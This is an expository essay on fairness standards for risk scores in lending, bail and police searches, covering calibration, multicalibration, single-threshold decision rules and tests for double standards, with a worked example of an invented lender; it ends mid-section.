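# Calibration, Threshold Rules and Tests for Disparate Treatment in Risk-Based Decisions

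## Risk scores, decisions and two meanings of discrimination

Banks, courts and police forces often decide how to treat a person by estimating how likely they are to have a bad outcome. A bank turns down an applicant who will probably default. A judge detains a defendant who seems likely to commit a crime before trial, and a police officer searches a car because the driver seems likely to be carrying drugs. The estimate may come from a statistical model or from someone's judgment. Either way, the decisions tend to fall more heavily on some groups than others, and economists, lawyers, statisticians and computer scientists have argued for decades over when that is unfair.

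One standard is calibration, which requires that among people with the same risk score, the outcome occurs equally often in every group. Another is a single threshold, which requires the decision maker to take the adverse action at the same level of risk for everyone. Analysts who have only the records of past decisions run statistical tests for a double standard, meaning different risk thresholds for different groups. A policy that passes one of these tests often fails another, even though they all sound like ways of treating like cases alike.

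The economic side of the debate goes back to Gary Becker's work on discrimination in the 1950s. The algorithmic side drew wide attention in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. They reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had marked black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, reviewed the definitions of fairness that computer scientists had proposed and compared them with the older legal and economic ideas.

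### Three decisions and what the records show

Decisions about loans, pretrial release and police searches have the same basic structure, but they differ in one way that matters a lot to anyone working with the data.

| Setting | Decision that harms the person | Bad outcome | People whose outcome appears later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Refusal | Default | Borrowers |
| Pretrial release | Detention | Offence before trial | Released defendants |
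| Police search | Search | Carrying contraband | Searched drivers |

Selective labels are outcomes that are observed after only one of the two possible decisions. In lending and pretrial detention, that is the lenient decision, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid or whether a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. In traffic stops, it is the decision to search, because police don't learn whether the drivers they let go unsearched were carrying contraband. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, studied 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and wrote this constraint into their model as an inequality, under which a stop can count as a hit only if it also counts as a search.

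All else equal, the same kind of unfairness toward a group raises a lender's success rate with that group but lowers a police force's, and the two directions are easy to confuse. A lender that is too strict with one group ends up with unusually good borrowers from it, while a police force that is too quick to search one group ends up with more searches that find nothing.

"The outcome" also needs a careful definition for people who never had the chance to produce it. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, give each person two potential outcomes, one for each decision, and at most one can be observed. In their study of police searches for weapons, one of the two is trivial, since an officer who doesn't search finds nothing. Bail is more complicated, because it lowers the risk of flight without removing it, so a defendant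 may fail to appear in court whether the judge demands bail or releases them without it. College admissions are more complicated still, because a rejected applicant may graduate from somewhere else, as Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, an expanded version of the 2018 review. The simplest convention is to define the outcome as what would happen under the lenient decision. Default then means default if the bank makes the loan, and an offence means an offence if the judge releases the defendant. The question hardly arises when police search a driver's car, since the decision to search doesn't change whether the car contains contraband.

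### Risk, scores and thresholds

Let X be everything the decision maker could know about a person at the time of the decision, and let x be one person's values, such as an applicant's age, income and credit history. Let G be the person's group, which is part of X whether or not the law allows its use. Let Y = 1 if the bad outcome occurs (or would occur) and Y = 0 if not. The decision maker sees X and has to act before seeing Y.

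Papers differ on which outcome Y = 1 represents. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) use it for repayment, so their lender approves applicants above a threshold, whereas a lender predicting default would refuse applicants above it. The mathematics is the same once every inequality is reversed.

A person's true risk is

r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x).

The true risk is the share of people with features x who would have the bad outcome. It depends on what the lender could know, so it isn't a fixed property of the applicant. If the lender gained access to bank statements, half of the applicants with a true risk of 30% might turn out to have a risk of 10% and the other half a risk of 50%, though none of them had changed.

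The risk distribution of a group describes how its members are spread over the levels of risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that its shape depends on how informative the features are. With very informative features, most people sit near 0% or 100%. With weak ones, they crowd around the group's average. The average itself stays put, because it always equals the base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome:

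E[r(X) | G = g] = Pr(Y = 1 | G = g).

Statisticians call this the law of iterated expectations. The average of the individual probabilities in a group equals the proportion of the group that will have the outcome. In the example, the bank statements split one set of applicants into two, with risks of 10% and 50%, but the average risk is still 30%. Two groups with different base rates must therefore have different risk distributions, whichever features are used. This causes many of the problems with popular measures of fairness.

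A risk score s(x) is the number that a model or an official produces. Ideally it is close to r(x), but it may not be. Some scores aren't even probabilities but whole numbers from 1 to 10. We need to distinguish s from r because a score can be badly wrong about individuals and still look acceptable when someone checks it group by group.

That leaves the decision, D. Write D = 1 for the adverse decision (refuse, detain, search) and D = 0 for the lenient one. Under a threshold rule, the decision maker sets D = 1 for everyone whose score is at or above some level t:

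D = 1 if and only if s(x) ≥ t.

A rule can use a single threshold t for every group, or group-specific thresholds, t_A for group A and t_B for group B. The usual argument for deciding by threshold at all starts from how bad each of the two kinds of mistake is.

### Right and wrong decisions

Two possible decisions and two possible outcomes make four cases. In lending they are these:

| | Would have repaid (Y = 0) | Would have defaulted (Y = 1) |
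|---|---|---|
| Lender refuses (D = 1) | False positive | True positive |
| Lender approves (D = 0) | True negative | False negative |

Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that they attach no value judgment to the word "positive". In one of their examples, a positive decision is an offer of a diabetes test, which a patient may or may not want. In lending, as set up here, a positive decision is a refusal to make a loan.

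The false positive rate is the share of people treated as high risk among those who would not have had the outcome:

false positive rate = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0).

For a judge, this is the detention rate among defendants who would have committed no offence if released. The false negative rate runs the other way, as the share treated as low risk among people who would have had the outcome:

false negative rate = Pr(D = 0 | Y = 1).

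A lender's false positive rate is the share of good applicants, meaning those who would have repaid, whom it refused. People often confuse this with the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. The two can differ widely and can move in opposite directions. A lender also can't calculate either error rate directly from its records, since it doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid.

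Demographic parity requires every group to receive the adverse decision at the same rate, meaning that Pr(D = 1 | G = g) is the same for every g. The definition doesn't include the outcome Y, so Corbett-Davies and Goel hesitate to call demographic parity a measure of error. A lender could satisfy it by refusing the same fraction of each group at random.

### What counts as discrimination

US law has two main theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. In a footnote to *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a case about trucking jobs, the US Supreme Court called proof of a discriminatory motive critical, but said the motive can sometimes be inferred from the difference in treatment alone.

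Disparate impact means an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, whatever the intent. The standard case, given in the same footnote, is an employment practice that is neutral on its face but falls more harshly on one group and has no justification in business necessity. The theory rests on particular statutes, and its place in lending is now unsettled because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed it from the federal equal-credit regulation, effective July 21, 2026. The courts may or may not accept this change, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

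Economists instead classify discrimination by what the decision maker gains or loses from it. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) recalled that earlier economists had mostly assumed that employers care only about productivity and customers only about the quality of the goods. He added "discrimination coefficients", which let people's preferences depend directly on race or sex. For example, a worker may refuse a well-paid job under a black or female boss, or a customer may avoid a black car salesman. Taste-based discrimination, in the sense that grew out of this work, is a double standard that hinders the decision maker's own goals. An employer who passes over exceptionally qualified minority applicants loses the money they would have made for the firm.

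Statistical discrimination does not require such a taste. The decision maker uses group membership to improve a prediction, for a purpose unrelated to prejudice. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of car insurers that charge men more because men have more accidents. Becker credited the theory to Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow, who developed it in the early 1970s. He also pointed out that if employers believe members of a minority are less productive, those people have less reason to invest in education and training, which can make the belief true. A generalization may therefore be accurate and still have caused harm.

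Using group membership for prediction affects the estimate of r(x), while a taste for discrimination affects the threshold t. Gaebler and Goel therefore define discrimination as a difference between the groups' thresholds. Simoiu and colleagues say that officers discriminate against black drivers if they require a lower probability of contraband to search them than to search white drivers.

This definition suits the available evidence. Police departments and banks record their decisions and, for some people, the outcomes, but they don't record motives. An analyst may be able to infer the thresholds from decisions and outcomes, so researchers testing for "disparate treatment" in practice look for a double standard. But a double standard can exist without disparate treatment in the legal sense, and vice versa.

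Suppose an officer searches any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband, and suppose that race helps predict contraband on his stretch of road. Two drivers behave identically, but he puts one at 8% and the other at 12% solely because of their race, and searches only the second. If his estimates are right, he has applied the same threshold to both drivers, so there is no double standard to find. He has still searched someone because of race. Simoiu and colleagues acknowledge that the law bars officers from doing this outside narrow circumstances, such as when they have a reliable description of a suspect, even if it would help them find contraband. They still test only for taste-based discrimination, as is normal in the empirical literature. Ayres (2002), in *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices*, argued that tests comparing how often searches succeed are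 underinclusive as tests of disparate treatment, because they are poorly suited to catching statistical discrimination.

The opposite case is a lender whose staff don't know the employers in one part of town and overestimate the default risk of a group that mostly works there by five percentage points. They mean to refuse applicants whose risk is 20% or more, but they refuse members of this group whose true risk is 15% or more. This double standard is unintentional, and the lender loses good customers because of it. Becker's original definition covers this case. Corbett-Davies and Goel quote his 1957 remark that a decision maker may act out of prejudice or because he is "ignorant of their true efficiency", though they add that some later economists have reserved the term for intentional conduct. A court hearing a disparate treatment claim would still ask about motive.

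Researchers connect the statistical idea to both legal theories, which is perhaps the clearest sign that it belongs to neither. Ayres discusses comparing success rates as a test of disparate treatment. Jung and colleagues write that such a comparison can reveal a double standard "intentionally or not", and treat the finding as evidence of disparate impact. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a large American online lender, is also about disparate impact and uses a test that goes back to Becker. The auditors had every variable in the lender's underwriting model and checked whether loans to some groups were systematically more profitable, which would suggest that the lender had charged those borrowers too much for their actual risk.

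Computer scientists have added another definition. According to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), work on algorithmic fairness often equates disparate treatment with the use of protected variables. By that definition, the officer in the example engaged in disparate treatment and the lender's staff did not. The double-standard definition gives the opposite result. Readers of a study that "found no disparate treatment" should check which definition the researchers used.

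### An invented lender and three policies

A small made-up example shows how these ideas differ. A lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and each applicant has one of four levels of true risk.

| True risk of default | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 100 |
| 30% | 300 | 200 |
| 50% | 200 | 400 |
| 70% | 100 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
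| Base rate | 30% | 48% |

The base rates can be calculated from the rows above them. If the lender approved everyone in group A, it could expect 40 + 90 + 100 + 70 = 300 defaults, or 30% of the group. The same calculation for group B gives 480 defaults.

In this example, the lender knows each applicant's true risk exactly. No real lender does, but the assumption rules out bad data or a sloppy model as the reason a policy fails a test of fairness. Group B contains more high-risk people than group A, for unspecified reasons. In real life, these might include a long history of discrimination, which would bear on what a government ought to do about the gap but wouldn't change the calculations behind the lender's decisions.

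The lender chooses among three policies:

| | Score for members of A | Score for members of B | Refuses A from | Refuses B from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | True risk | True risk | 40% | 40% |
| Policy 2 | True risk | True risk | 40% | 60% |
| Policy 3 | 30% for everyone | True risk | 40% | 40% |

Policy 1 applies a single threshold to true risk. No applicant in the table has a risk of exactly 40%, so the threshold separates those at 30% from those at 50%.

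Under policy 2, the lender uses the same accurate scores but sets a different threshold for each group. It refuses an applicant from group A with a 50% risk but lends to an applicant from group B with the same risk.

Policy 3, like policy 1, applies one cut-off of 40% to all scores, but the scores differ. The lender ignores what it knows about the individual members of group A and gives each of them the group's average risk, 30%, while members of group B keep scores equal to their own true risk. The idea comes from Corbett-Davies and Goel, who describe how a decision maker can merge low-risk and high-risk members of a group and assign all of them the average risk of the merged set.

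## Calibration: when a score means the same thing for every group

All three of the lender's policies use calibrated scores, even policy 3, which gives everyone in group A the same 30%. In symbols, calibration requires that

Pr(Y = 1 | s(X), G) = Pr(Y = 1 | s(X)).

Once the lender knows an applicant's score, learning the applicant's group shouldn't change its estimate of the chance of default. Under policy 1, half of the applicants in each group who score 50% default. Under policy 3, the only score that appears in both groups is 30%. In each group, 30% of the applicants with that score default, although in A that figure is an average over people with very different risks. Policy 2's scores are calibrated even though it uses a separate cut-off for each group, because calibration doesn't restrict how the lender uses the scores.

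Scores equal to true risk are always calibrated, but Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that s(x) = 1 − r(x) is calibrated too. A lender that used this score with a 40% cut-off would make the same mistake in both groups, lending only to the applicants with a 70% chance of default, who score 30%, and refusing everybody else.

### Two conditions that look like calibration

A stricter condition requires the score to equal the observed frequency in every group, so that Pr(Y = 1 | s, G) = s. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls this "group calibration" and calls the weaker condition defined above "sufficiency". COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, so they could never meet the stricter condition. Suppose the lender halves every score, so that an applicant with a 50% risk scores 25%. The scores still mean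 the same thing in both groups, but they no longer match the default rates, and a cut-off of 40% would approve every applicant. A lender that knew about the halving could move its cut-off to 20%.

The other condition applies to yes-or-no decisions. It requires that the same share of refused applicants in each group would have defaulted, and sometimes requires the same of approved applicants. Calibrated scores don't guarantee this. Under policy 1, the lender refuses 300 members of A, of whom 170 (57%) would have defaulted, and 700 members of B, of whom 410 (59%) would have. These shares differ, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated and the cut-off is the same, because applicants at the 70% level make up a larger part of the refusals in B. Among approved applicants, the default rates are 19% in A and 23% in B.

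Pfohl and colleagues use "predictive parity" for the condition on decisions, while DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity*, use it for the condition on scores. Accounts of the COMPAS dispute also differ. According to Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, the developer answered ProPublica's complaint about error rates by saying that the scores were calibrated by race. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the same reply as an appeal to equal predictive values.

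### Checking COMPAS by race and by sex

To check calibration, an analyst sorts people by score, works out how often the outcome occurred in each group at each score, and adds error bars. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, did this with the records ProPublica had compiled on defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with a COMPAS score of 7, police later rearrested 60% of the white defendants and 61% of the black ones. The two groups' rates stayed close at other scores as well, so the authors concluded that COMPAS was calibrated by race. (They counted rearrests for any crime, which may not track actual offending equally well in both groups.)

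COMPAS scores are not calibrated by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women who scored 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5, and this two-point gap persisted across the range of scores. COMPAS did not account for sex in this comparison, and women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. So it makes little sense to ask whether a score is calibrated without specifying the groups.

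Small samples can make a miscalibrated score look calibrated. If the true rate is 60% and a group has 100 people at some score, the 95% error bar extends about 10 percentage points either way. With 25 people, it extends about 19 points. Liu and colleagues, like many analysts, treat overlapping error bars as a sign of calibration, but bars that wide can overlap even when a score is seriously unfair to the smaller group. Overlap is also a lenient test in larger samples. If 55% of 200 people in one group and 66% of 200 in another have the outcome, the bars overlap, yet a direct test of the difference rejects equal rates at the 5% level.

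A large number of records doesn't always mean a large sample, because the same people may appear repeatedly. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated two groups with 50,000 records each, then added 10,000 records from just ten more people to one group. Treating every record as a separate person reversed the conclusion about which group the score favoured. Their own test, which gives each person the same total weight however many records they have, recovered the original pattern.

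Summary measures can also hide errors in a small group's scores. The expected calibration error, a common measure, sorts people into score ranges and averages the gap between score and outcome rate, weighting each range by the number of people in it. If scores are off by 20 points for a group that makes up 2% of the population, that group adds at most 0.4 points to the total. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the error within each subgroup and takes the largest. This solves the weighting problem, but a tiny subgroup may have the largest error partly by chance.

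### One threshold on a score, two thresholds on risk

Suppose a judge detains every defendant who scores 7 or more on COMPAS. The rearrest rate among defendants who score 7 is below 50% for women and above 60% for men, so the judge is detaining women at a lower level of risk than men, even though the cut-off is the same for both.

Suppose the lender scores group A correctly but overestimates the risk of everyone in group B by 20 percentage points, and refuses anyone who scores 40% or more.

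| Score | Default rate in A | Default rate in B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | No applicants | Approve |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | Approve |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | Refuse |
| 70% | 70% | 50% | Refuse |
| 90% | No applicants | 70% | Refuse |

A 40% cut-off on the score corresponds to a true risk of 40% for A and 20% for B. Compared with policy 1, the lender rejects another 200 members of B, all with a 30% risk, while approving members of A with the same risk. Of those 200, 140 would have repaid.

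In general, let c_g(s) = Pr(Y = 1 | s, G = g) be the outcome rate at score s in group g. If this rate rises with the score, a single score cut-off t is equivalent to a risk cut-off of c_A(t) for group A and c_B(t) for group B. Pfohl and colleagues and DiCiccio and colleagues both describe miscalibration in these terms. In the example, everyone in a group with the same score has the same true risk. Real scores are coarser, so c_g(t) is only the average risk of the people in group g at the cut-off.

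A bigger error can satisfy the definition when a smaller one doesn't. If the lender overestimated group B by 25 points instead of 20, nobody in B would have the same score as anybody in A, and calibration would hold because there would be no one to compare. DiCiccio and colleagues illustrate this problem with a lender that scores all men below one half and all women above it. To fix it, they also require that people with a higher score in one group not have a lower outcome rate than people with a lower score in the other. The 25-point error fails this condition, since members of B who score 35% default less often than members of A who score 30%.

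There are two ways to repair such a score, and they lead to the same decisions. The lender can correct the scores for each group and keep one cut-off, or leave the scores alone and use a different cut-off for each group. A judge who wanted to hold men and women to one standard of risk could detain men from a COMPAS score of 7 and women from about 9. That looks like a double standard, but for equally risky people it removes one. (Whether the law allows a judge to do it is a separate matter.)

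A decision maker who only says yes or no doesn't need the score to be right everywhere. Suppose the lender's only mistake is to give members of B with a 70% risk a score of 90%. It would have refused them anyway, so nobody's treatment changes. DiCiccio and colleagues call a rule "marginal outcome fair" if the groups have equal outcome rates exactly at the threshold t:

Pr(Y = 1 | s = t, G = A) = Pr(Y = 1 | s = t, G = B).

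When scores are calibrated at the cut-off in every group, correcting them elsewhere changes no decisions, provided that the outcome rate rises with the score in each group. Otherwise, some people far above the cut-off might be safer than those at it. Selective labels can make this proviso hard to check, and DiCiccio and colleagues note that a lender might have to approve some applicants beyond its cut-off at random to find out. Calibration at the cut-off is also not enough if the lender later moves the cut-off, or if it uses the score to set interest rates, because an error at any score then costs somebody money.

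### Why accurate training tends to produce calibration

Liu and colleagues showed that calibration is often a by-product of ordinary training, in which a computer searches for the model with the smallest average prediction error. Contributors to the debate often treat it as something designers must impose on a model.

Take the members of one group who have score s, and let c be the share of them who have the outcome. If the model gave them c instead of s, its average squared error on these people would fall by exactly (s − c)². Any gap in calibration is therefore also a chance to make the model more accurate, and a model with almost no room for improvement must be almost calibrated. For squared error, Liu and colleagues prove that

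calibration gap ≤ 4 √(excess loss).

The calibration gap is the average distance between the score and the outcome rate in the person's own group at that score. The excess loss is how much larger the model's error is than that of the best possible predictor, which knows both the features and the group. For a single group with a share p of the population, the gap is at most 2 √(excess loss / p), a limit that rises as the group gets smaller. With an excess loss of 0.0001, the average gap over everyone can be at most 4 percentage points, but the gap for a group that makes up 1% of the population could be as large as 20. Actual gaps may be much smaller than these upper limits. The paper also proves that in the worst case no learning method can do substantially better, and the gap shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of the group's members in the training data.

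Their result requires a flexible enough type of model, enough data, and features that roughly reveal a person's group. The last requirement surprises people, because designers often leave race and sex out of a model to make it fair. Leaving them out sometimes does little harm to calibration. Liu and colleagues trained a simple model on records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Without race and gender, the scores were only slightly less calibrated, and the error bars still overlapped in every tenth of the score range.

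Ignoring race and gender did more harm in consumer lending. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* used 79,251 loans from 2019 to train a model that ignored both, as US law requires of lenders. The model was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but it clearly underestimated the risk of black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. A second model that included race and gender was calibrated for all of these groups, yet it was hardly any better at telling defaulters from the rest. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the first model ranked the defaulter as riskier 66.5% of the time and the second 66.7%. A lender that checked only this kind of accuracy would therefore miss the first model's miscalibration. Switching to the second model would lower approval rates by an estimated 3 percentage points for black applicants and raise them by an estimated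 1.5 points for women.

Two limitations make this finding less certain. The lender withheld its real risk score, so the auditors had to build a substitute from the same variables. They also had to infer race and gender statistically, mainly from names. But they found a consistent pattern in the lender's own interest rates, which should rise with its estimates of risk. At the same rate, black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

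General credit scores show a similar pattern by race. *Credit Access in the United States* (Hendren, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) links credit-bureau records with census and tax data for more than 25 million Americans. It reports that black Americans have much lower credit scores by age 25, but that the scores still understate the difference in delinquency, so at any given score black borrowers fall behind on payments more often. By the standard of calibration, the scores favour black borrowers, though the paper notes that other definitions of bias give the opposite answer.

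Language models are a harder case, because nobody has trained a general-purpose one to minimise its error on a lender's or a court's outcomes. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave 17 models short descriptions of people from US census data, asked questions such as whether each person earned more than $50,000, and used the probability the model assigned to each answer as its score. The scores were informative but badly calibrated. Models without chat training gave too many people scores near the middle, while chat-trained models were overconfident. In the two worst cases, black people received lower scores than other people with the same actual rate of high income. These models are now old, and the chat-trained ones did better when the researchers asked them to state a probability. The results are still a good reason to check calibration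 before using such a score, since a model can rank people well and still give very inaccurate probabilities.

### Multicalibration

COMPAS passed the calibration check for race but not for sex, and a score that passed both might still fail for young women or for men without a high-school diploma. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposes multicalibration, which requires a score to be approximately calibrated for every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap and don't have to involve race or sex. For example, the collection might contain every group defined by combining four recorded attributes, as long as the group isn't too small. The paper uses the stricter sense of calibration, in which scores match frequencies.

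Their algorithm checks the groups and patches the scores wherever it finds a problem:

1. Give everyone a score of 50%.
2. Divide the scale of scores into narrow ranges.
3. For each group and each range, find the group's members whose scores fall in that range, and skip the set if it is very small.
4. Compare their average score with their outcome rate in the data. If the two differ by more than a chosen tolerance, shift all of these people's scores by the difference.
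5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no set fails.
6. Give everyone in the same range the average score of that range.

The procedure also works on the scores of an existing model. Under policy 3, everyone in group A scores 30%. Suppose the group's homeowners are exactly the 400 members with a 10% risk. If the collection includes homeowners in A, the algorithm finds that their default rate is 20 percentage points below their score and lowers their scores to 10%. The members of A who still score 30% are now the other 600, who have a default rate of 43%, so the algorithm raises their scores to 43% on its next pass.

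Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this process eventually ends, even though fixing one group's scores can worsen another's. They track the total squared distance between the scores and the true risks. Every patch reduces this distance by at least a fixed amount, and it can't fall below zero. The guaranteed limit on the number of patches can be very high, however. If the tolerance and the width of the ranges are both 0.1 and every group contains at least a tenth of the population, their proof allows up to 1.6 million patches.

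The example also shows how much the choice of groups matters. With a cut-off of 40%, the lender used to approve everyone in A. It now refuses all 600 people who don't own homes, including 300 whose true risk is 30%. Multicalibration protects those 300 only if the collection includes a group that distinguishes them from the others. If the lender never recorded anything that distinguishes them, no collection can include such a group. The method also treats the recorded outcomes as correct, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that it doesn't address unfair data.

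The algorithm needs more data and computing than an ordinary check. The amount of data grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the running time grows in proportion to that number, and the paper shows that this is hard to avoid in general. Because the sets in step 3 depend on earlier patches, an algorithm that keeps consulting the same sample will also start to fit chance patterns in it. To limit this, the paper uses a technique from data privacy that reveals a noisy outcome rate only when the current score is far off, and otherwise just confirms that the score is close enough.

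Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that one can multicalibrate an existing model with almost no increase in its squared error, and that the model becomes more accurate if the patches change the scores a lot. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains that patching also makes the model more complicated, since every patch adds another rule.

The idea had little use in industry for years, but that has started to change with MCGrad, a faster method that doesn't require anyone to list the protected groups in advance. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGrad* that hundreds of models in use at Meta include the method, and that it often improves other measures of performance. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) studies language models that grade other models' answers. In that study, MCGrad beat two methods that correct all scores in the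 same way, on all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. Two other methods that correct scores within groups sometimes did no better than those two, mostly on the two smallest datasets.

A separate patching step isn't always worth the data it uses. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which ordinary training aimed at plain calibration produced better multicalibration, on some tasks, than setting part of the data aside for patches. The work of Liu and colleagues suggests we should expect this when the features already reveal the groups. When they don't, as with the women in Broward County, more training on the same features won't close the gap.

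## Threshold rules: the case for one standard of risk

With a calibrated score, a lender knows how likely an applicant is to default. The highest risk worth accepting depends on how much the lender earns from a good loan and how much it loses on a bad one. The lender can calculate this cut-off from those amounts with simple algebra, and if the amounts are the same for every group, the cut-off is too.

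### Deriving the threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel give a value to each combination of decision and outcome. Suppose the lender in the running example earns $2,000 when a borrower repays, loses $3,000 when one defaults, and neither earns nor loses anything when it refuses a loan.

| Symbol | Meaning | For this lender |
|---|---|---|
| b00 | Benefit of approving someone who repays | $2,000 |
| c01 | Cost of approving someone who defaults | $3,000 |
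| c10 | Cost of refusing someone who would have repaid | $0 |
| b11 | Benefit of refusing someone who would have defaulted | $0 |

The first digit in each symbol is the decision D and the second is the outcome Y. An applicant with true risk r repays with probability 1 − r, so the expected value of approving the loan is

b00(1 − r) − c01 r = b00 − (b00 + c01) r,

and the expected value of refusing it is

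−c10(1 − r) + b11 r = −c10 + (c10 + b11) r.

Both are straight lines in r. The value of approving starts at b00 and falls as the risk rises, while the value of refusing starts at −c10 and rises (for this lender, it stays flat at zero). The lines cross at

t = (b00 + c10) / (b00 + b11 + c01 + c10).

Approving an applicant is better if their risk is below t, and refusing is better if it is above t. For this lender, t is 2,000 / 5,000 = 40%, which is the threshold policy 1 uses. On average, a loan earns $500 if the applicant's risk is 30% and loses $500 if it is 50%.

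A lender can easily count the same money twice in this formula. The sum b00 + c10 is the difference in value between the two decisions when the applicant would repay, so it should include the $2,000 profit only once. If the lender entered the profit under b00 and again under c10, as profit lost by refusing, its threshold would be 4,000 / 7,000 = 57%, and it would make loans that lose money.

For bail, two amounts are enough: the social and financial cost of detaining someone, c_det, and the benefit of preventing a crime, b_crime. Releasing a defendant counts as zero. Detaining someone who would have offended is worth b_crime − c_det, and detaining someone who wouldn't have costs c_det. The formula shrinks to

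t = c_det / b_crime.

If a crime does twice as much harm as a detention, the judge should detain defendants whose risk is 50% or higher. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 25%, which means accepting four detentions at that level of risk to prevent one crime. If a detention does more harm than the crime it would prevent, the threshold is above 100% and the judge should release everyone.

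The same algebra works for medical tests. In the 2023 version of the review, Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that if early treatment for diabetes is worth 50 times the cost of a test, doctors should test everyone with at least a 2% risk. The formula can also be used to work out the value of treatment implied by a threshold. The review discusses a recommendation to screen patients with a risk of at least 1.5%, which makes sense if treatment is worth about 67 times the cost of the test.

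### Why a single threshold is optimal

Subtract the value of the lenient decision from the value of the adverse one, and the difference is K(r − t), where K is the sum of all four amounts ($5,000 for the lender). Now let d(x) be the probability that a policy takes the adverse action against someone with features x, so that policies can decide partly by lot. Compared with being lenient to everyone, the policy's average gain per person, in units of K, is

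V(d) = E[d(X)(r(X) − t)].

Corbett-Davies and colleagues call the bail version of this "immediate utility". They also write it as E[Y d(X)] − t E[d(X)], the crimes prevented minus t for each detention. The two expressions are equal because r(x) is the average of Y among people with features x.

The proof considers each x separately. Since d(x) must lie between 0 and 1, the product d(x)(r(x) − t) is largest when d(x) = 1 if r(x) is above t, and when d(x) = 0 if r(x) is below t. If they are equal, the choice makes no difference. A policy that maximizes this product for every x also maximizes its average, so no policy does better than taking the adverse action against everyone whose r(x) is at or above t. A person's group can affect the estimate of r(x) but not t.

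The 2017 paper also assumes that there are people at every level of risk, which makes the best policy unique. In the running example it isn't unique, because any cut-off above 30% and up to 50% leads to the same refusals.

Another argument for a single threshold holds whatever the costs are, as long as they are the same for everyone. Suppose a judge detains a defendant with a 40% risk and releases one with a 60% risk. Swapping them would prevent an expected 0.2 crimes while keeping the same number of people in jail. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore say that a judge using any other policy could switch to a threshold rule and detain fewer people for the same level of public safety.

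Under policy 1, the lender refuses 300 members of A (200 with a 50% risk and 100 with a 70% risk) and 700 members of B (400 and 300). Its net gain, in units of K, is the sum of r − 0.4 over everyone it refuses. For A this is 200 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.3 = 50, and for B it is 400 × 0.1 + 300 × 0.3 = 130. The total is 180. At $5,000 a unit, policy 1 makes the lender $900,000 more than lending to everyone would. A stricter or a more lenient cut-off does worse:

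| Refuses everyone from | Gain in A | Gain in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 110 | 130 |
| 40% | 50 | 130 | 180 |
| 60% | 30 | 90 | 120 |

The 40% threshold gives the highest gain within each group as well as overall, so the lender isn't giving up money in one group to make more in the other.

### From the best policy to a fair one

So far this is a result about total value, and a policy could maximise total value and still be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel think a threshold rule is also fair, because it judges everyone by the same standard. Their argument needs roughly four premises:

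1. The score is the best available estimate of each person's risk.
2. Each kind of mistake costs the same, whoever suffers it.
3. Effects on other people, and later effects, are small enough to ignore.
4. Treating people equally means treating equally risky people the same way.

The first three premises are what make the single threshold the best policy, and the fourth makes it a fair one.

The calibration checks showed that the first premise is false for women's COMPAS scores, and the remedy is to correct them. A subtler problem is that "best available" depends on how hard someone looks. A court could often get a fuller criminal history by asking other jurisdictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel treat the effort of gathering more data as one more factor to weigh, and they note that a short list of features usually provides most of the predictive power. That is reassuring about overall accuracy,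 but errors could still be large for an unusual group.

### When mistakes cost some people more

The 2017 proof assumes that all violent crimes are equally bad and that detention costs the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that both assumptions can go without much change to the mathematics. What changes is the meaning of the rule, because the threshold on risk becomes personal:

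t(x) = c_det(x) / b_crime.

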